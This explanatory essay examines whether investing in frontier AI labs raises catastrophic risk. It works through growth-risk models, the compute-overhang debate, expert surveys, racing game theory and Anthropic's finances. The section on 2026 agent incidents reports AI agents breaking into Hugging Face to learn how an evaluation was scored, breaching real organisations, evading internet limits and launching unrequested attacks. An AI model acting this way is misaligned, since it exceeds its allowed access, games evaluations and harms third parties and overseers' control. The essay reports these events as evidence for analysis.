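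This argument is about speeding up all technology together, but investment in frontier labs speeds up something much narrower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster progress adds danger. In it, the hazard is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* reflects safety measures that improve over time regardless of technology. After *t* years, *x* equals (1 + *t*)^(−2). If *A* equals the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 14%. If *A* equals (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

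Gan's model of AI has the same structure, since safety knowledge grows with time while capability grows with research compute. Investment in a lab mostly speeds up *A* rather than *x*, because little of the money appears to go to safety research. The example therefore fits investment in a frontier lab better than their main result does.

They also assume that governments regulate well. They accept that poor policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so they do not oppose regulation.

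Even with good policy, step risk makes it uncertain whether faster progress adds danger. In a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of step risk. They made the monthly step hazard proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the monthly hazard but halves the number of months needed for the same progress, so the total stays the same. Gan's formula assumes that ζ is 1. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the pace raises the total by 41%. This could happen if developers who introduce several new systems at once miss problems that they would have caught one at a time. If ζ is 0.5, the total falls by 29%.

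In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to studies that treat zero growth as perfectly safe. They write that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate may have an upper limit when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the growth rate.

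To see how such a limit arises, suppose that crossing some dangerous stage carries a state hazard of 1% per year, plus a step hazard of 16% divided by the number of years. The total is 17% if the crossing takes one year, 8% if it takes four, and 10% if it takes eight, so four years is the safest choice. Even with a safest pace above zero, the present pace could still be much too fast, so it doesn't follow from the paper that risk "is outrun" and that waiting only compounds it, as 2PM, a business newsletter, concludes.

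In the state-risk model, the height of the peak in risk makes no difference to the argument, provided the world has to cross that peak. This answers an early objection in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, that the argument fails if advanced AI creates a high enough peak. The same commenter made the better point that society could spend more on safety without changing its rate of growth. If that spending lowers the peak, there is a reason to do it before the world reaches it.

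### The overhang argument

Another defence of investing early is that it prevents a sudden jump later. If chips keep getting cheaper while AI developers hold back, the result is a compute overhang, a stock of chips that developers could use for advanced AI but have not yet used. Whoever starts again can then train a far larger model than the last one, or run a vast number of copies of it, and nobody will have had time to study the stages in between.

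In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans. A gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt, and he thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. According to the Alignment Forum's copy, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many at the company thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff, partly because an early start would leave "less of a compute overhang".

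A commenter on the forum LessWrong illustrated how large an overhang could become. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, it falls 256-fold in 20 years. A project that would cost $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion, which many more companies and governments could afford.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If so, a month of safety research achieves more once such models exist, and it could make sense to build them early and slow down afterwards. Gan's formula can represent this if the monthly gain in safety knowledge rises with *F*.

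The overhang argument supports using chips that already exist, but not building more of them. Yet about a year after the essay, news organisations reported that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for chip factories. The article *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out the conflict. If human-level AI needs nearly all the computing power the world can supply, the shortage of chips limits how fast anyone can go further, and new factories would remove that limit. In the LessWrong discussion of the article, its author later put OpenAI's 2025 compute deals at up to $1.5 trillion.

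Defenders of the chip plans replied that no stock of idle chips builds up if developers put every new chip to work at once and learn from the results. That reasonably describes a lab as busy as Anthropic. But chips already in use can be reassigned, whether they now serve a lab's customers or belong to a company outside the frontier labs. If someone found a much better algorithm, there would be many more chips to run it on than in 2023. So the building boom has probably increased the largest possible jump in AI capabilities.

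In the scenario in Gan's companion paper, compute quadruples every year even while research waits, so a lab that starts its takeoff a year late can match the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. This overhang builds up because someone keeps buying chips during the delay, and it would be much smaller if investors stopped paying for them. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to pausing research while compute keeps growing, but a weak reason to fund that growth.

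OpenAI has since moved away from the idea that AGI will arrive as one sudden breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If progress is gradual anyway, the case for spending early to prevent a sudden jump is weaker. Altman's 2023 essay also suggested that the leading developers might one day have to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. OpenAI instead planned to triple its compute spending in 2026.

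Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, call the overhang argument "pretty bad" in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on their book's website. They say that humanity is too far from solving alignment. Small steps help only if people can learn enough from each one before taking the next.

### What experts estimate

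How much a month matters depends on how large the danger is to begin with, and estimates of that danger vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophe as an event that affects around a tenth of humanity but allows for recovery, and an existential catastrophe as one that permanently ends humanity's prospects. Most surveys ask about existential catastrophes, so their results leave out disasters that civilisation would survive.

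Katja Grace and colleagues published the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in 2024. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using three versions of the question that differed in the cause and the period.

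| What respondents had to estimate | Median |
|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the last figure should not be higher than the first. Different people answered each version, and the change in wording apparently doubled the median. About 15% of invited researchers took part, and skill at building AI does not make someone a good forecaster. The survey shows that belief in a substantial risk is common in the field, but it cannot establish whether the true figure is 2% or 20%.

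The same researchers asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. So not all experts who worry about AI accept the second premise.

People with a record of accurate forecasting gave much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The median was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among the forecasters. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. Both surveys took place well before the AI agents of 2026.

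Some prominent researchers are more worried than the median. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Hubinger and Amodei at Anthropic have given figures in the same range. Unlike these figures, the AI Futures Project's 75% assumes that the takeoff has begun and that nobody slows it down. Using it in Gan's formula as the chance that AI will ever cause a catastrophe would leave out the possibility that the takeoff never comes.

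### How much goes to safety

Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in a sample week, one of the few such figures a lab has published. That was about 4% of all its compute, close to the 5% that Gan assumes. His model gives diminishing returns to spending on both safety and capability. At a 4% share, safety knowledge grows at about 95% of his standard rate. At 20%, it grows at 1.5 times the standard rate, and a year of research would leave 21% of the hazard instead of the 36% left at the standard rate.

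One week at one company is little evidence about the industry, and compute is an imperfect measure of safety work because some safety research needs few chips and some capability work also makes models more reliable. But the published evidence on preparation for extreme risks is not encouraging. Grey and Segerie reproduce a 2025 index in which the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on existential safety. The best grade was a D, which went to Anthropic. The institute was not a neutral judge, since it had called for a pause in AI development two years earlier.

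### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during evaluations with faulty settings, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI paused some of its training after these events.

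In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The Next Web reports 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Gan's terms, this looks like a state hazard that rises with capability.

These incidents are better evidence about whether developers can control AI than about whether it could cause extinction. They happened in tests and training, often after developers had given the agents hacking tasks, and ordinary users of Astra get a version with safeguards. But the developers did not intend the real intrusions, and their precautions failed to prevent them. So when Anthropic warned investors that its models might outrun its safeguards, this had already happened on a small scale.

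### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks the industry is spending money on the wrong technology. In September 2026, Alliancy reported that he called large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mostly from text, have a poor grasp of the physical world and cannot plan reliably. If he is right, more compute for these models will not bring superintelligence much closer. The acceleration argument would then fail, whatever the value of a month, because *s*, the number of months that each dollar saves, would be very small.

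LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He argues that humans compete for power because they evolved as a social species, whereas engineers can choose an AI system's objectives and build in limits. He expects safety to improve along with the technology, as it did with jet engines. Nobody could have worked out in 1930 how to make a jet airliner safe, and engineers solved the problem by building and improving engines.

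The July attack fits part of this account. The agents showed no sign of seeking power over people, and the investigation found faults for OpenAI to correct. But the agents did damage while pursuing a narrow goal that nobody had given them, a kind of failure that alignment researchers have long described. They were also built on the technology that LeCun considers a dead end, so an AI system does not need human-level intelligence to escape its developers' control.

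His comparison with jet engines works for failures of this size. Engineers could study a crashed aircraft and change the next one. After an existential catastrophe, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody could learn from the mistake, so safety research would have to solve the problem beforehand.

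## Why competing firms move faster than they would together

A lab whose leaders believe slower progress would be safer may still refuse to slow down, because a competitor could take its customers and investors. If the competitor's AI then caused a catastrophe, the lab would have given up its lead without preventing it. Economists' and philosophers' mathematical models of this situation differ on how strong the pressure to race is and whether firms can resist it. Much of the difference comes from how rivals respond in each model when one firm waits.

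### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

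A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, the team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε × *se*/µ on average.
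2. It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/*n* on average.
3. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If µ is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, while the gain stays the same. A larger µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skipped precautions.

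Knowing more about the race makes it more dangerous in this example. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only the precautions its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so the danger is greater when the race is close.

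Adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a short simulated race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. This finding came from exploratory analysis rather than a planned test, so it is only limited evidence of how people may react to losing ground. Because an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, the experiment doesn't show whether people would risk a disaster that also hit everyone else.

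### When two firms would rather pace

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and never see what the others do next, but real labs watch each other for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. The paper came out in September, after Amodei had called on the industry to pace its development, advancing slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

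Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a hazard rate λ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This is all state risk, so it continues during a pause if the more capable firm is still above the threshold.

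A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β when they advance at the same pace.

To see when pacing pays, start with two equally capable firms exactly at the threshold, and let the hazard above it be constant.

1. If both pace at speed *g*, they stay safe and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). With a discount rate *r*, all future profits together are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times a firm's current annual profit.
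2. If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but each firm may lose everything at any time. The hazard works like a higher discount rate, so future profits are worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) times current profit.
3. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *r* − *g*(α − β) is no larger than *r* + λ − (α − β). The discount rate cancels, which leaves

*λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

The right side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. If safety advances at half of racing speed, so *g* is 0.5, and α − β is 0.04, the condition is λ ≥ 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or a hazard of at least 2% a year. With a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 12.5 times current profit, while racing is worth 14.3 times current profit at a hazard of 1% and 11.1 times at a hazard of 3%.

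In the general version, the hazard can rise as capability moves further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh then replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value as it has under the varying hazard.

These firms care only about their own profits, so they ignore the losses to the eight billion people who would share the disaster. At a 1.9% annual risk of disaster they would rather race, even though that amounts to a 17% chance within ten years. If they gave any weight to other people's losses, they would slow down at a lower level of risk.

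### Why firms may race anyway

The condition compares both firms pacing with both firms racing, but each firm controls only its own speed. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α on each unit of capability it gives up, without the benefit of a slower rival.

Suppose a leader at the threshold has a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader paces for a short time, it avoids the hazard λ, because the more capable firm sets the danger. But it gives up 1 − *g* units of capability per year, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α. This second cutoff depends on α itself. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the difference α − β is still 0.04, and the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

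| Hazard in this example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing; lasting pacing from a tie at the threshold is impossible |
| 2% to 5% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing; a race that never lets up is no longer stable |

Between 2% and 5%, both firms would get higher payoffs by pacing together, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, because the short period of safety it gains doesn't make up for losing its lead.

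Two firms can escape this trap if each goes slowly for as long as the other does and races permanently if the other speeds up. The threat works only if each firm believes the other is following the same plan.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall to 1% and 2.5%. Patience can also help when the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, because the most dangerous years of a race then come late, and firms that discount the future heavily give those years little weight. Investors who press a lab for quick returns could therefore make pacing harder.

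Whether firms pace also depends on where they start. Firms already far above the threshold would have to stop and wait for safety research to catch up, without growth and with dangerous models still in use. If the gap is large enough, even firms that would have paced had they started at the threshold keep racing. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 suggest that some capabilities already exceed what the labs can control, although nobody can say by how much.

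### Hidden progress

A lab can see its rivals' released models, but not the ones they use internally. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that breaks an understanding to limit the pace of development can race unseen during the lag and gain a lasting lead.

The lag matters most when the hazard is just above the lower cutoff. In the example above, again with a discount rate of 10%, the firms cannot pace at a hazard below 2%, even if they see everything. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, they can pace at 2.1% if the lag is no longer than about five months, and at 3% if it is no longer than 4.8 years. Above 5%, they can pace however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a lab's internal research could shorten the lag.

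In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information makes the race more dangerous, because teams use it only once, to decide how much to cut back on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect cheating and respond. Labs that release new models every few months look more like these firms. That could change near the end of a race, if one more advance would settle the winner for good and leave no time to respond.

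### How large the effect could be

Gan puts three competing labs into the takeoff model. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

Each lab has a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay:

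*hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

If one rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab could gain on the others by being early, so the labs would accept a month of delay for a safety gain of only 0.25%. When they race, they require a gain 33 times as large.

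Two forces raise the racing hurdle. The first is competition for the prize. The second is an externality, because each lab counts its own loss from a catastrophe but ignores what its two rivals would lose. Gan removes these forces one at a time.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all losses from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
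| No contest, but each lab counts only its own loss | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the losses reacts three times as strongly to anything it gains from speed, including the prize.

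The 0.06% research share is close to a halt in capability research. In the model, compute still doubles every six months, so it would grow nearly 3,000-fold over the 69 months. Investors seem unlikely to pay for that growth while labs do almost no capability research. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by at most a year. Under that rule, labs put 7.7% of compute into capability research and arrive after 30 months, with a 47% chance of catastrophe. This second result is a more realistic guide to what an agreement might achieve in his scenario.

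### More labs, open publication and one lab's restraint

In Gan's model, competition becomes fiercer as the number of labs grows. Two labs put 11% of compute into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50% and face a 75% chance. Four labs put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that the danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may slow down somewhat in response, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

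Open publication has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring progress and danger to the whole industry. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some research private, so some of the competition would remain. Foreign rivals could also use what the labs publish. Gan models catastrophe as a loss of control, so the model does not cover criminals who might use the findings.

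In this scenario, if one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would achieve. If the lab slows down less, its rivals slow down a little when the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up when it is small.

Racing also reduces the benefit of more safety work. If every lab devoted 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, because the work would be less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share. For this reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but lets each company choose its own speed.

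### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months and 75% for racing labs are inputs to the model, and Gan chose the contest sensitivity that makes the labs put half their compute into capability research. From these, the model estimates how the same labs would behave under other rules.

That estimate depends on the inputs. If the contest were half as sensitive to a head start, racing labs would use 8% of their compute for capability research, arrive after 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as sensitive, they would use 95% of their compute this way and face an 81% chance.

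If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, so competition would account for 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Removing the contest for the prize would explain 69% of that reduction if it were done first and 20% if it were done second, an average of 44%. Firms' disregard for their rivals' losses would then matter more than the prize.

Gan's approach breaks down if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because labs would then not choose a 50% research share at any contest sensitivity. Surveyed AI researchers' median estimates of 5% to 10% are below that level, although they also cover futures without a takeoff. The approach also breaks down for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months.

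The labs in the model also keep the same research share throughout, and their payoff omits revenue from customers along the way. A real lab could speed up when a rival falls behind, or slow down to serve more customers. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but its direction is better supported, since Fudenberg and Koh's quite different model also produces races that both firms would prefer to avoid.

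### Racing at an expected loss

One might hope that a large enough catastrophe would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. He considers two players, which could be countries or companies, deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *p* the AGI is safe and worth *V* to the player that deployed it. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. In the simplest version the winner takes everything:

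- the leader's payoff is *pV − (1 − p)D − I*
- the follower's payoff is *−(1 − p)D*

Leader and follower face the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, so it cancels when a player compares the two payoffs, and the player prefers to lead whenever *V* > *I*/*p*. But deployment is worth its risks only if *V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

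Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the chance of safety is 80% and a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion. A player then deploys if AGI is worth more than $125 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than about $2.6 trillion. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe raises the second threshold to $5.1 trillion and leaves the first unchanged, so it deters no one and widens the range of values at which players deploy at an expected loss.

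The effect grows if a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, equal to *D* times the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If the player puts its own AI's chance at 85% and its rival's at 80%, the benefit is $500 billion, five times the cost of deployment. The player would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let the rival go first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, and an investor who funds the lab that seems most careful reasons the same way.

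The cancellation depends on the assumption that a player that waits faces the same chance of catastrophe as one that deploys, because its rival is sure to deploy instead. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for a year, the player that waited would be safe for that year, and *D* would count against going first. Tan recognises this when he compares the race with nuclear deterrence, where holding back preserves peace, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. He also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals can cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He answers that their players decide before a race begins, whereas his are already in one.

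The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also in a race, but if the hazard is high enough, the leader slows down even when its rival never will. Slowing down reduces the danger because the danger comes from the leader's own models until the rival catches up. Tan's result therefore fits cases where several rivals are ready to make a final decision at the same time. It fits less well when one lab is clearly ahead, because that lab can keep the most dangerous model out of use for a while by holding back.

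### What more money does to a race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a second model in which firms can race at an expected loss. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Gan's model leads to a similar conclusion about crowded markets, but in that model each added lab brings its own compute.

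Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Unlike Tan's players, these firms can avoid the problem if there are few enough of them.

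Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the same cutoff. When the number of firms is below the cutoff, they can spend some of the money on safety and the danger when AGI arrives may fall, but with more firms the danger rises. Funding can therefore speed up AI and still make it safer, contrary to the second premise of the acceleration argument. Nobody has measured whether today's handful of frontier labs is above or below the cutoff.

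The risk also depends on who gets the money. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. Funding that helps the runner-up close half the gap raises the chance to 80%, while funding that extends the lead to 0.6 lowers it to 40%. Founding a new lab adds a competitor, which Gan's scenario treats as more dangerous still. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, the timing of the AI's arrival doesn't affect safety, so the model leaves out what safety researchers might have learned if the leader had received less money and finished later.

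Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. If a company can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab nearly stops, but only part of the way. In both models, a lab can sincerely want rules that bind everyone and still race without them. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for regulation by AI companies "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint", since common limits relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

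### When competition rewards safety

In many industries, competition makes products safer, because customers avoid companies whose products hurt them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar effect among businesses that use AI. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it faces penalties. More safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

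A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it win customers from its competitors. In one example using Tsoy's equations, two firms sell similar products, and safety training would cut either firm's total costs by 10%. With plausible starting values, a firm that does the training alone raises its profit by 36%, before paying for the training, while its competitor's profit falls by 13%. If both do it, each firm's profit rises by only 21%. Each firm therefore has a stronger reason to invest in safety than the two would have if they decided together. The same desire to get ahead drives Gan's labs, but in this example a firm gets ahead by being safer.

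The incentive to invest in safety is weaker for the company that supplies the AI model. All the firms that use the model benefit from the supplier's safety work but do not pay for the full benefit, so the supplier may invest too little. Frontier labs are in this position when they sell access to other businesses. However, Tsoy's main economic model has only one provider, so it does not show how competition between labs would affect safety investment.

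In other models, the reward for safety depends on who suffers from an accident and whether anyone finds out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a setback hits only the developer that skipped precautions, and is more likely the more often it skipped them. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers may find out that a developer skipped precautions and refuse its products. If they don't find out, developers share the market in proportion to their speed, so one that skips precautions and works 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival gets 60% of the market instead of half. If the chance of exposure is above one in six, its expected share falls below half, and caution is more profitable unless the precautions cost more than the business they protect. This calculation leaves out the prize for finishing the race first, which would make skipping precautions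 more tempting.

Competition can therefore reward safety when accidents are frequent enough for customers to notice, when customers can trace the harm to one company, and when that company loses business to safer rivals. Bad advice, toxic answers and unreliable software meet these conditions. Tsoy limits his results to such lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. A catastrophe that destroyed every lab would leave customers no safer rival, and a lab cannot build a reputation for preventing an event that has never happened.

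The July attack on Hugging Face falls in between. The victim and the company responsible, OpenAI, were both known, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to prevent another attack. But the agents escaped during an evaluation, not while working for a customer, and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by buying a different company's model. Customers' choices put much more pressure on labs to make their products safe to use than to make the development of those products safe for everyone else.

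## Whether a heavily funded firm can still slow down

In most of these models, a firm can slow down whenever it wants. But a real lab has ordered compute years ahead, borrowed money and sold shares to people who expect growth, so it may lose more than its place in the race if it slows down. Anthropic is the clearest test case because it has published its finances and the rules for who controls it, and its leaders say they will go as slowly as safety requires.

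### Could Anthropic afford to stop?

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Payments for the rest continue until 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

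| Period | Committed spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's compute bill. From October 2027, compute will cost on average 1.7 times the company's current revenue. Growth could close that gap quickly. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* reports that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Two more quarters at 47% would bring revenue to nearly $150 billion a year.

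Suppose instead that Anthropic stopped improving its models in October 2026 and its revenue stayed flat. It would earn $288 billion by the end of 2030, $159 billion less than its compute bill. UA.News reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines at the end of September. The November share sales raised about $105 billion more. Together, these funds would cover the shortfall and leave about $93 billion, or $22 billion a year, for staff, sales and everything else. Those other costs ran at roughly $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* links to a donation-matching programme. On these rough figures, Anthropic could pay its bills for about four years without growing.

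Flat revenue is an optimistic assumption for a lab that has paused while its rivals have not. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. If revenue immediately fell by half, Anthropic would run out of money around the middle of 2029. So it can afford a pause of several months, and probably one of a year, but it could not pause indefinitely while customers left for better models.

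The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for chips but don't require it to train stronger models on them. During a pause in capability research, it could give the chips to safety researchers or use them to serve more customers, who already want more compute than it has. Most of its compute goes to research and internal use, so it could reassign a lot. Revenue might even rise in the first months of a pause. The financial pressure would come later, once rivals had clearly better models to sell.

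### Contracts, debt and shares

Anthropic can't easily reduce its spending commitments. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that they came to at least $518 billion in an early draft of the company's prospectus. For about 80% of that sum, Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the compute. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference.

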